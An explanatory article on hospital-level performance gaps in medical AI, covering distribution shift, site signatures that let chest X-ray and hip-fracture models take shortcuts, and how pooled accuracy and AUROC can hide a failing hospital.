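# Why medical AI performs differently from one hospital to another

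## What a hospital-level performance gap is

Many medical AI models take patient data, such as an X-ray image or a series of blood results, and return a score for how likely the patient is to have some condition. A hospital-level performance gap is the difference between such a model's performance at the hospitals where its developers trained and tested it and its performance at one particular hospital. Such gaps are common. *All models are local* (2023) summarises a study by Singh and colleagues, who tested a mortality prediction model at 179 healthcare facilities in the United States. They found widespread differences in the data between facilities, which significantly affected the model's performance.

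A hospital considering a medical AI model wants to know whether the model will work on its own patients, with its own scanners, laboratory and staff. The developer can usually point to good results from elsewhere, often as a pooled score, which is a single performance figure computed over the patients of several hospitals together.

### Internal and external tests

A site is one hospital, laboratory or hospital system whose data researchers treat as a unit. In an internal test, researchers test a model on new patients from the sites that supplied the training data. In an external test, they test it on patients from a site that supplied none. Developers with data from several hospitals often keep one, called the held-out hospital, out of training and use it for an external test.

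Papers use several terms for these tests. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, define "external validation" as evaluation on a different but relevant dataset that played no part in the model's development. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count new patients from a later period as external. The *CheckList for EvaluAtion of Radiomics research (CLEAR)*, a reporting guideline for studies that compute numerical features from medical images, counts data as external only if they come from another institution, and it reserves "validation" for the data developers use to tune a model. "External testing" is the safer term, partly because "validation" can mean either tuning or testing, and the *CLAIM 2024 Update* (2024), a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, recommends it.

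A good internal result shows that the model did not merely memorise its training patients, but it doesn't show how the model will perform in a new setting. Riley and colleagues expect performance to change there because the patients differ and the same symptom or measurement may be more or less predictive.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 hypothetical patients at one hospital a 2%, 10% or 50% risk of having a condition, and doctors later establish who had it.

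| Predicted risk | Patients | With the condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 686 |
| 10% | 160 | 16 | 144 |
| 50% | 140 | 70 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

The prevalence, meaning the share of patients at the hospital who have the condition, is 10%. The hospital sets the alert threshold, the score above which the model flags a patient, at 30%. The model then flags 140 patients, including 70 of the 100 with the condition, so its sensitivity is 70%. It leaves 830 of the 900 patients without the condition unflagged, so its specificity is 92%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 70 out of 140, or 50%.

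A threshold of 5% would raise the same model's sensitivity to 86% but lower its specificity to 76% and its PPV to 29%. Sensitivity and PPV therefore mean little when reported without the threshold used.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. The patient with the condition scores higher in 69,076 pairs, and the two patients tie in 16,808. Counting each tie as half gives 77,480 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.86. Whether that is good depends on the problem. Riley and colleagues remark that 0.8 might count as high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 where prediction is difficult.

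Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 16 of the 160 patients with a predicted risk of 10% had the condition, and the other two rows agree just as well. A model that doubled each risk would rank the patients in the same order and keep its AUROC of 0.86, but it would be poorly calibrated. A doctor using it to decide on treatment would see a risk of 20% for patients whose actual risk was 10%.

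### How hospitals differ

Statisticians write the input data as X and the label (condition present or absent) as Y, and describe a hospital by the joint distribution P(X, Y), which is how often each combination of input and label occurs there. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) sorts the differences between hospitals by which part of this distribution changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), differs between hospitals, but the probability of the condition given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that is trained on elderly patients and then used at a hospital on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic. Images also depend on the equipment. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) describes a brain-tumour model developed on scans from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used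 in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines, which would produce a different image of the same brain. The paper calls this "acquisition shift" and distinguishes it from "population shift", in which the patients themselves differ. A relation learned in one population can remain valid in another, as long as the training data covered the kinds of patient found there. After a change of scanner, engineers usually have to make the images more alike.

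The condition may also be more or less common. P(Y) then changes but P(X|Y) does not, so the number of patients with the condition changes but they look the same as before. Guan and colleagues describe a model trained at a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and used at another where 20% do. At the rates in the table, the model with its threshold at 30% would flag 140 patients with the condition and about 62 without it among 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not change. The PPV rises from 50% to 69%, so the predicted risk of 50% is now too low for the flagged patients. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, falls from 90% to 88%. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy and the F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV), two of the most common measures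 in medical image analysis, both depend on prevalence.

A real case in the opposite direction comes from radiotherapy. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports on a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiation treatment, which was applied unchanged to 100 patients in an external cohort where the complication was less common. The AUROC was 0.708 in the development cohort and 0.718 in the external one. But the predicted risks were far too high, with a calibration error that corresponds to actual odds of roughly a third of the predicted odds. With only 100 patients, the external AUROC is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.576 to 0.831), so the evidence that the model ranked patients equally well in the external cohort is weaker than the evidence that it overestimated their risks.

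Finally, two hospitals may label the same patient differently. Guan and colleagues call this change in P(Y|X) concept shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the example of an international project in which some centres use slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists label the images at one centre and trainees at another. A model that has learned one centre's scale will make apparent errors at another even if the scanners and patients are identical.

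If only the prevalence differs, a hospital that knows its own prevalence can correct the predicted risks with Bayes' rule. There is no such formula for differences in labelling, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* concludes that the centres may have to recalibrate their labels or re-annotate some of the data.

In practice, these differences occur together. In the brain-scan example, the research patients were also older than those in the clinic, and age affects both how the brain looks and which types of tumour occur. The software may also give no sign of trouble. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, use the term "silent failures" for cases where a system keeps making predictions without a warning even though the data no longer meet its assumptions.

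### A shifted hospital and a harder hospital

A low score at a new hospital can mean that the model transferred poorly, but the task may also be harder there for any model. For instance, the hospital's patients may resemble one another more closely, which gives a model less information to tell them apart. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models* compared risk models built and tested in a range of populations. No outside model did better in a population than the model fitted to that population. The best attainable AUROC was 0.663 in one population and 0.789 in another, so a model that scores 0.66 in the first is performing about as well as any model can there.

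In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying such changes, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain why comparing internal and external scores, as researchers commonly do, cannot separate the two situations. The scores come from different test patients, who also differ in how they relate to the training data, so either difference can produce a gap.

Researchers can test whether a model does worse at a new hospital because its training data didn't match that hospital's data or because the task is harder there. They set aside a group of patients from the new hospital and score the original model on them. They then train a second model of the same design, replacing part of the original training data with data from other patients at the new hospital so that the total amount stays about the same, and score it on the same test group. If the second model does much better, the task was feasible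 at that hospital and the mismatch hurt the original model. If both do equally badly, the task is probably harder there, at least for models of that design with those inputs.

Ideally the second model would be trained only on the new hospital's patients. Koh and colleagues point out that a fair comparison would then need as many labelled patients from the new hospital as the original training set contained, and such numbers are rarely available. The practical substitute is to train on a mix of patients from the old hospitals and the new one. The second model then has to fit all of them at once, often with little data from the new hospital, so it may understate how well a model could perform there. This makes the control better at showing that a mismatch exists than at ruling one out.

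Medical statisticians use a version of the same idea for simpler models. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, took a model that predicts death within six months of a head injury from the patient's age, movement response and pupil reactions. It had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its development data. They tested it in 14 other studies, then refitted it in each, meaning that they kept the three predictors and estimated their weights afresh from the new patients. Three of the results show how little the external score reveals by itself:

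| Study | AUROC of the original model | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SKB | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Refitting the model did not improve its score in SLIN, and Nieboer and colleagues attribute the lower score there mainly to a more uniform group of patients. The score in SKB was the same, but it was partly due to the original weights. In HIT I, the score was slightly higher than at development, which would have looked reassuring, but it was 0.07 below what the same three predictors could achieve in those patients. These were separate clinical studies, not single hospitals, and a refitted model has an advantage because it is scored on the same patients used to set its weights. A difference of a few hundredths therefore deserves some caution, though the gap in HIT I is harder to dismiss.

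Another approach keeps the model fixed and adjusts for differences between patients. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, used a Dutch registry of patients who received a new aortic valve through a catheter. From the five hospitals with the most patients, 10,693 in all, they held out each hospital in turn, trained a model on the other four to predict death within 30 days, and tested it on the one held out. At four of the five hospitals, the model did worse than in the internal test. They then reweighted the held-out patients so that, as a group, they resembled the patients of the training hospitals. For three of those four hospitals, the gap shrank or disappeared, which suggests that it came mostly from differences between the patients. At the fourth, the gap remained, so it probably involved something other than the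 measured patient characteristics, such as overfitting or a different relation between those characteristics and death.

This method tests whether a model still works for patients like those it was trained on, which is mainly of interest to the hospitals that developed it. It does not measure how well a locally trained model could do. An adopting hospital also has to treat patients unlike those in the training data, so it cannot set them aside. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues split each held-out hospital's patients by their similarity to the training data, prediction error was markedly higher for the dissimilar group at all five hospitals.

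### Three applications

Researchers have closely studied how model performance differs between hospitals in three applications. In the first, a model scores a chest X-ray for signs of pneumonia, a lung infection. The image also contains traces of the hospital and scanner that produced it, and a model can learn to use these as a shortcut for predicting the label.

The second is detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes, using Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope slides from five hospitals in the Netherlands. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, the model receives a small square of a slide and predicts whether the centre of the square contains any tumour tissue.

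The third is the sepsis alert, which is meant to flag a life-threatening reaction to infection using the vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in a patient's electronic record. Epic, which sells hospital record systems, announced that it would fit the new version of its sepsis model to each site's patient mix, according to *All models are local*.

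## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital and the scanner

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a chest X-ray model that works at one hospital also works at others. They used 158,323 frontal X-rays from three American sites: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. An image counted as pneumonia if the radiologist's report described findings consistent with it. The prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, a difference Zech and colleagues attributed to sicker patients and more liberal labelling at Mount Sinai.

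The model was a DenseNet-121, an image-recognition neural network with 121 layers and about seven million adjustable weights. It had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and Zech and colleagues trained it further on X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. They chose this design to reproduce CheXNet, a pneumonia model with a published internal score on the NIH images. At NIH and Mount Sinai, they assigned 70% of the patients to training, 10% to tuning and 20% to testing. They held out Indiana and used it only for testing.

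### Results at home and away

Zech and colleagues trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The two single-site models gave these AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Training hospital | Internal test | Test at the other training hospital | Test in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (0.721–0.778) | 0.695 (0.683–0.706) | 0.725 (0.644–0.807) |
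| Mount Sinai | 0.802 (0.793–0.812) | 0.717 (0.687–0.746) | 0.756 (0.674–0.838) |

Performance dropped significantly in three of the five comparisons. The two models trained at a single hospital each did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but their drops in Indiana were smaller and not statistically significant. The model trained on both hospitals did significantly worse in Indiana, where its score was 0.815, down from a pooled score of 0.931.

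The two non-significant results are weak evidence that the models transferred well, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model at Indiana is compatible with both no drop and a larger drop than the one at NIH.

Both single-site models were tested on the same images, so the results also help to show whether a model scored poorly because it was unsuited to the hospital or because the task there was harder. On the Mount Sinai images, the NIH model scored 0.695 and the local model 0.802, so the task was feasible and the NIH model was poorly suited to it. On the NIH images, the local model scored only 0.750 and the Mount Sinai model 0.717. Most of the Mount Sinai model's fall from 0.802 to 0.717 may therefore come from a harder task or noisier labels at NIH. However, the NIH model was trained on roughly 950 images with pneumonia, compared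 with roughly 10,000 for the Mount Sinai model, which could explain some of the gap between them at Mount Sinai.

A drop of a few hundredths in AUROC can mean many more false alarms. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme by setting the alert threshold separately for each test so that the model caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At that sensitivity, the Mount Sinai model had a specificity of 43% at its own hospital and 18% at NIH. Of 1,000 patients without pneumonia, it would have flagged about 570 at Mount Sinai and 825 at NIH. In Indiana, the specificity was 9%, but there were only 39 pneumonia cases, so the threshold depended on one or two patients with unusually low scores. All these figures benefit from resetting the threshold for each test, which a hospital that adopted the model with its original threshold would not have done.

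### How an X-ray reveals its origin

To look for an explanation, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to predict which hospital an X-ray came from. On new patients, it correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). For Indiana, which supplied far fewer training images, it was correct on 737 of 771 (95.6%).

Features that reveal an image's hospital or device in this way form a site signature. One easily visible part of it was the small metal marker that radiology technicians place in the corner of the field to show which side of the body is which, because hospitals use different markers. The markers strongly influenced the network's prediction, but the network did not need them. Its last image-processing layer divides an X-ray into a 7-by-7 grid of regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of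 the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such regions. This suggests that cropping out the marker would leave most of the signature in place, although a small patch of pixels might not be enough on its own, because the values in each region also draw on neighbouring parts of the image. Zech and colleagues suspect that the signature also comes from subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress their images.

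A network could also tell departments apart within a single hospital. Trained on portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, it distinguished ward patients from emergency patients without a mistake on 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images. The researchers looked through the images by hand and found that this was possible because the wards used Konica Minolta devices and the emergency department used Fujifilm devices. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white, and with distinctive text on them. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8% in the emergency department. A model developed and used entirely within Mount Sinai could therefore have raised a patient's pneumonia score because of the make of the scanner.

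Zech and colleagues built networks specifically to recognise the hospital, and their result shows only that some network can extract this information from the image. A network trained to find pneumonia might ignore it. To show that a model uses a site signature, researchers have to change the signature, or its relation to the disease, and observe a change in the model's scores or performance.

### The prevalence experiment

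A pneumonia model will probably use the signature if it can, because training adjusts the network's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels. Suppose 34% of the training images from one hospital show pneumonia and 1% of those from another do. A network that recognises the hospital can reduce its errors by predicting about 34% for every image from the first and 1% for every image from the second, without any information about the lungs. The signature is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Within either hospital, it raises or lowers all patients' scores together, so it doesn't help to rank them. At a third hospital, whose images may resemble the first's in some respects and the second's in others, it can push scores up or down for reasons unrelated to pneumonia.

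Zech and colleagues tested this by building five artificial groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the rate was the same for men and women. The groups differed in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. For each group, the researchers trained a new model and tested it internally, on other patients with the same split, and externally, on patients in Indiana.

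| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the hospital gave no information about the label, and the internal and external (Indiana) scores were almost the same. When pneumonia was concentrated at one hospital, the internal score rose and the external score fell. The amount of data, the number of cases, the two hospitals and the network design were the same in all five groups, so they cannot explain the pattern. A rule that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have an AUROC of 0.5 in the balanced group and about 0.76 in the group with prevalences of 9.9% and 0.1%.

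The shortcut is the most plausible explanation for the internal gains, because the internal score rose whichever hospital supplied most of the cases. If Mount Sinai's cases were easier to recognise, that could explain a higher score on a test with more of them, but not the rise when nearly all the cases came from NIH, where the original models had performed worse.

The evidence that the shortcut did harm in Indiana is less firm. The intervals there overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and 0.552 to 0.730 for the model trained with 9.9% prevalence at Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues report significance tests comparing each model's internal score with its Indiana score, but none comparing one Indiana score with another. Also, when nearly all the cases come from one hospital, the model learns what pneumonia looks like almost entirely from that hospital's patients and labels, which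 could hurt its performance elsewhere even without the shortcut.

Zech and colleagues say their main limitation was a lack of detailed patient information, so they could not determine which factors produced the hospital-specific bias. They also caution that a model can score higher on external images than on internal ones, for instance if a physician selected clear examples for the external set.

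### COVID-19 models and swapped markers

In 2020, many groups published models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their training images with COVID-19 came from one source and those without it from another, so anything that revealed the source also revealed the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with NIH images from before the pandemic. The second was meant to be a fairer case because its 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 negative images came from the same region, Valencia in Spain, and from a shared research team, although from different periods and partly different hospitals.

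Models trained on the first dataset did well in internal tests but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish dataset. Models trained on the Spanish dataset also did well internally and poorly on the first, so collecting images from a single region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations for the gap. One was that a very flexible network might be more prone to learning irrelevant details, but simpler models had the same gap. The other was that the two datasets might have defined COVID-19 differently, since the published images probably showed visible disease while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

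The researchers then looked for the features that the models used. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence on a prediction, sometimes picked out the lungs, but they also picked out side markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. A second method used networks that learn to redraw a negative X-ray so that it resembles a positive one. These networks made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The data contained both real signs of disease and easier ways to predict the label.

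A highlighted region is only a clue, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images directly. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the logarithm of the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to its top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply. These figures come from individual images, so they don't measure how often a marker would change a diagnosis. But the lungs stayed the same, so the edits show that the models used the markers and the patient's position.

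Some shortcuts can also work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the external images as in the internal ones, and that the same difference in patient positioning was present in both datasets. If such a feature is associated with COVID-19 at both places, a model that relies on it will pass the external test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They measured the half of the performance that was lost, but inferred how much of the remainder was due to shortcuts, based on what the models could have used.

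How easily a model can learn shortcuts depends on how people assembled the dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that each respond to a single kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness, could separate COVID-19 images from the others. It reports that the sharpness and contrast networks could both do so in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but that neither could in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

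### Hip fractures and matched patients

Researchers can edit a visible marker out of an X-ray, but they can't easily erase a signature spread across the whole image. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) left the images unaltered and changed which patients they used for testing.

Researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai health system, taken on 12 devices from four manufacturers. About 3% showed a fracture. From the images alone, their models predicted the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, the manufacturer with 0.98, whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority with 0.79, and the fracture itself with 0.78. Even before any training on fractures, the scanner was the greatest source of variation between the images.

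Hospital routines were also strongly associated with fractures. A model given only facts such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, without the image, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

Badgeley and colleagues then tested the fracture model on several groups of patients. Each group contained the same 207 images with a fracture and about as many without one. They chose the fracture-free images in different ways:

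| How they chose the images without a fracture | AUROC of the same model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

A model that recognises broken bone should still work in the last group, because matching removes only the association between fractures and everything else, leaving the fractures as visible as before. The AUROC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58) is indistinguishable from chance, so the model had been predicting fractures almost entirely from patient characteristics and hospital routines that it could infer from the image. Matching on age and sex, the usual precaution, would not have revealed this.

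The model's design probably made the result more extreme. Badgeley and colleagues reduced the images to 299 by 299 pixels, which blurs fine fracture lines, and had only 572 training images with a fracture. They also compressed each image into ten numbers that captured the largest differences between X-rays. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so the model's input reflected the scanner more than the bone.

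By contrast, a second hip-fracture model, developed by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, Australia, kept its AUROC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues applied the same kind of matching. It was trained on about twice as many images, all from emergency department patients, with a fracture rate of 12%. One network located the hip joint and cropped the image around it, and a second analysed the cropped area at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Adelaide data contained fewer variables to match on, so the test could have missed a dependence on other variables. But an AUROC of 0.99 makes such a dependence unlikely, and it suggests that a model with enough cases and a close view of the bone need not rely on the shortcut.

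Badgeley and colleagues consider it harmless for a model to raise its score because a patient appears old or the order was urgent, provided the model works entirely on its own. But if a doctor combines that score with the patient's age and the urgency of the order, the same evidence counts twice. In a simulation, a method that combined the image score with patient data as if they were independent had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together, a small but statistically significant difference. A shortcut can also fail when a doctor most needs help. Zech and colleagues mention that many NIH images of a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it, so a model that relies on detecting the tube would miss patients who have not yet been treated.

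### Foundation models

These studies used networks trained for a particular diagnosis. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained once on a big collection of images. The model turns each new image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the developer then trains a small classifier on the embeddings. If the embeddings contain a site signature, every classifier built on them can use it.

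The signature is certainly still present in the images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network trained to tell apart the four large public collections that much chest X-ray research depends on, and reports strong, easily learned signatures in them. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, ran the same kind of test on these collections, a medical version of the computer vision exercise "Name That Dataset".

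Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined the embeddings that 18 public foundation models produced for 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 American sites. A simple linear classifier used these embeddings to predict the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, with an average accuracy of 85.7%. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right 31.9% of the time. For the institution, out of 37, the accuracy was 46.6%, against 20.3% for always guessing the most common one. The manufacturer was much easier to predict than the institution. Institutions that use the same equipment may be hard to tell apart, and the 79 sites belonged to only three health systems.

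Only two of the 18 models had been developed specifically for chest X-rays, and several had learned from everyday photographs or microscope slides. Embeddings can contain information that identifies the scanner even when the model has had no medical training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) shows this with brain MRI scans from six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier identified the site with a score of 0.948 from the embeddings of a model trained on about 41,000 brain scans. The score was 0.956 with an untrained copy of the model, which had random weights, and 0.95 with the scans themselves, shrunk to a coarse grid of 12 by 12 by 12 points. The site signature was already in the scans, and training neither created nor removed it. Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result, so differences in those characteristics between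 sites' patients do not explain it. The study has a single author and covers only brain MRI, so its numbers may not hold for chest X-rays, but the comparison with an untrained network would be easy to repeat on them.

Rahbar's result strengthens the objection that a decodable signature need not affect a diagnosis. If random weights preserve the signature, finding it in an embedding is almost no evidence of how a classifier reaches its decisions. Rahbar also removed the directions in the embeddings that let a linear classifier identify the site. Classifiers that predicted a single label for each patient did no worse without them, but a model that outlined brain structures did worse, which suggests that the same directions also carried information about anatomy.

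*RoentMod* (2025) comes closer to testing what chest X-ray foundation models rely on. It describes software that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray while preserving the patient's anatomy. Radiologists judged 93% of the edited images realistic. Researchers can use these images to see whether adding one disease changes a model's score for another. In these tests, both conventional models and a foundation model used unrelated diseases as shortcuts. Training a conventional model on both real and edited images corrected the problem and improved performance on external data for five of six diseases. The edits don't alter the traces a scanner leaves in the image, so the tests show that a foundation model can take shortcuts, but not whether it uses the hospital or scanner as one.

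## How a pooled score hides a failing hospital

How far a bad result at one hospital lowers a pooled score depends on the measure and on the hospital's share of the patients.

### Accuracy

Pooled accuracy is the number of correct classifications at all hospitals divided by the number of patients. It equals the average of the hospitals' accuracies, weighted by how many patients each hospital contributes. Suppose five hypothetical hospitals test the same model:

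| Hospital | Share of patients | Accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 95% | 38.00 |
| B | 30% | 94% | 28.20 |
| C | 15% | 93% | 13.95 |
| D | 10% | 92% | 9.20 |
| E | 5% | 60% | 3.00 |
| All | 100% | | 92.35 |

The pooled accuracy is 92.4%, although the model is wrong about two in five patients at hospital E. If it were as accurate there as at D, the pooled figure would be 94.0%, only 1.6 percentage points higher. Five hospitals with an accuracy of about 92% each would produce the same pooled score. The failure is easier to notice in the error counts, because 200 of the model's 765 errors among 10,000 patients occur among the 500 patients at E.

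Giving each hospital the same weight lowers the average to 86.8%. The lower average might prompt someone to look further, but it doesn't show which hospital has the problem.

Pooled sensitivity and specificity are also weighted averages, but a hospital's weight is its share of the patients with the condition for sensitivity and its share of the patients without it for specificity. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, NIH supplied about 72% of the images in the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set but only about 8% of the pneumonia cases. The model could have missed every case at NIH and still reached a pooled sensitivity of about 90%.

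### Why the pooled AUROC is not an average

The AUROC behaves differently because it compares patients in pairs, and in pooled data the two patients in a pair can come from different hospitals. Call patients with the condition positives and those without it negatives. To compute the pooled AUROC, imagine drawing one positive and one negative at random from all the hospitals together:

1. The positive comes from hospital i with probability p_i, which is that hospital's share of all positives.
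2. The negative comes from hospital j with probability q_j, which is that hospital's share of all negatives.
3. The two draws are independent, so this combination of hospitals has a probability of p_i × q_j.
4. Within this combination, the positive outranks the negative with probability A_ij, counting a tie as half.

Adding up all the combinations gives the pooled AUROC:

A_pool = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j A_ij

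When i and j are the same hospital, A_ij is that hospital's own AUROC. The other terms compare patients from different hospitals. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) derived this formula to study differences between demographic groups and calls the cross-group terms xAUC. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) proves the same result for any division of the data. In its example of six people in two groups, the pooled AUROC is 0.89, but the AUROC within one of the groups is 0.5, no better than chance.

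With several hospitals, cross-hospital pairs can easily outnumber within-hospital pairs. If the five hospitals above all had the same prevalence, only 28.5% of pairs would consist of two patients from the same hospital. Pairs within hospital E would make up 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. If the AUROC at E dropped from 0.90 to 0.50 and all other comparisons stayed the same, the pooled AUROC would fall by just 0.001. A real failure would probably also affect comparisons between E's patients and everyone else's, but fewer than 10% of all pairs include a patient from E. Only a perfect pooled score rules out a weak hospital, because a pooled AUROC of 1 requires every within-group and cross-group term to be 1, as *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) points out for two groups.

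### The jointly trained pneumonia model

The cross-hospital terms can also push the pooled AUROC above the score at every hospital. The model that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had a pooled AUROC of 0.931 (95% confidence interval 0.927 to 0.936), but it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The test set contained 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the prevalences in the full datasets, 34.2% and 1.2%, Mount Sinai had about 92% of the positives and NIH about 80% of the negatives. The formula then gives these shares of pairs:

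| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of all pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | 80.5% |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.0% | at least about 98% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | not known |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 73.3% |

The two within-hospital rows contribute 0.149 and 0.050 to the pooled AUROC, so the cross-hospital rows contribute the remaining 0.733. The third row can add at most 0.017, even if the model ranks every pair in it correctly, which leaves at least 0.715 for the second row. That row's share of all pairs is 0.730, so the model must rank at least about 98% of them correctly (0.715 / 0.730).

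Zech and colleagues published the AUROCs, the prevalences and the test set sizes. The shares of pairs and the 98% figure are derived from those numbers and do not appear in the paper. The derivation assumes that the prevalences in the test set were close to those in the full data.

So the model was right at least about 98% of the time when it compared a pneumonia case from Mount Sinai with a negative image from NIH, but much less often when both images came from the same hospital. A model can achieve this by recognising which hospital an image came from. After a reviewer's comment, Zech and colleagues tested a simple rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by the prevalence at their hospital, and it had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set. The formula gives nearly the same result. The rule ranks every pair in the second row correctly and every pair in the third row wrongly,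 and it ties on the rest, so its AUROC is 0.730 + ½ × (0.185 + 0.068), or about 0.857. The published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that the prevalence in the Mount Sinai test set was slightly higher, at about 35.8%, which raises the result to 0.860.

The 98% may partly reflect real differences between the patients. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, so its pneumonia cases may have looked more obviously abnormal next to NIH's negative images than next to its own. The models trained at a single hospital help to check this, because they had no chance to learn in training that pneumonia was more common at one hospital than at the other. On the same test set, the NIH model had a pooled AUROC of 0.773 and the Mount Sinai model had one of 0.862. By the same calculation, the NIH model ranked between 79% and 81% of the pairs in the second row correctly, and the Mount Sinai model between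 89% and 91%. Differences between the patients may therefore explain why this comparison was easier than the others, but probably not the rise to 98%. Zech and colleagues also think it likely that the joint model had adjusted its predictions to the prevalence at each hospital.

Training on data from both hospitals did little to improve the score at either one. At Mount Sinai, the joint model scored 0.805 and the local model 0.802. At NIH, the joint model scored 0.733 and the local model 0.750. Almost all the gain in the pooled score came from pairs with one patient from each hospital.

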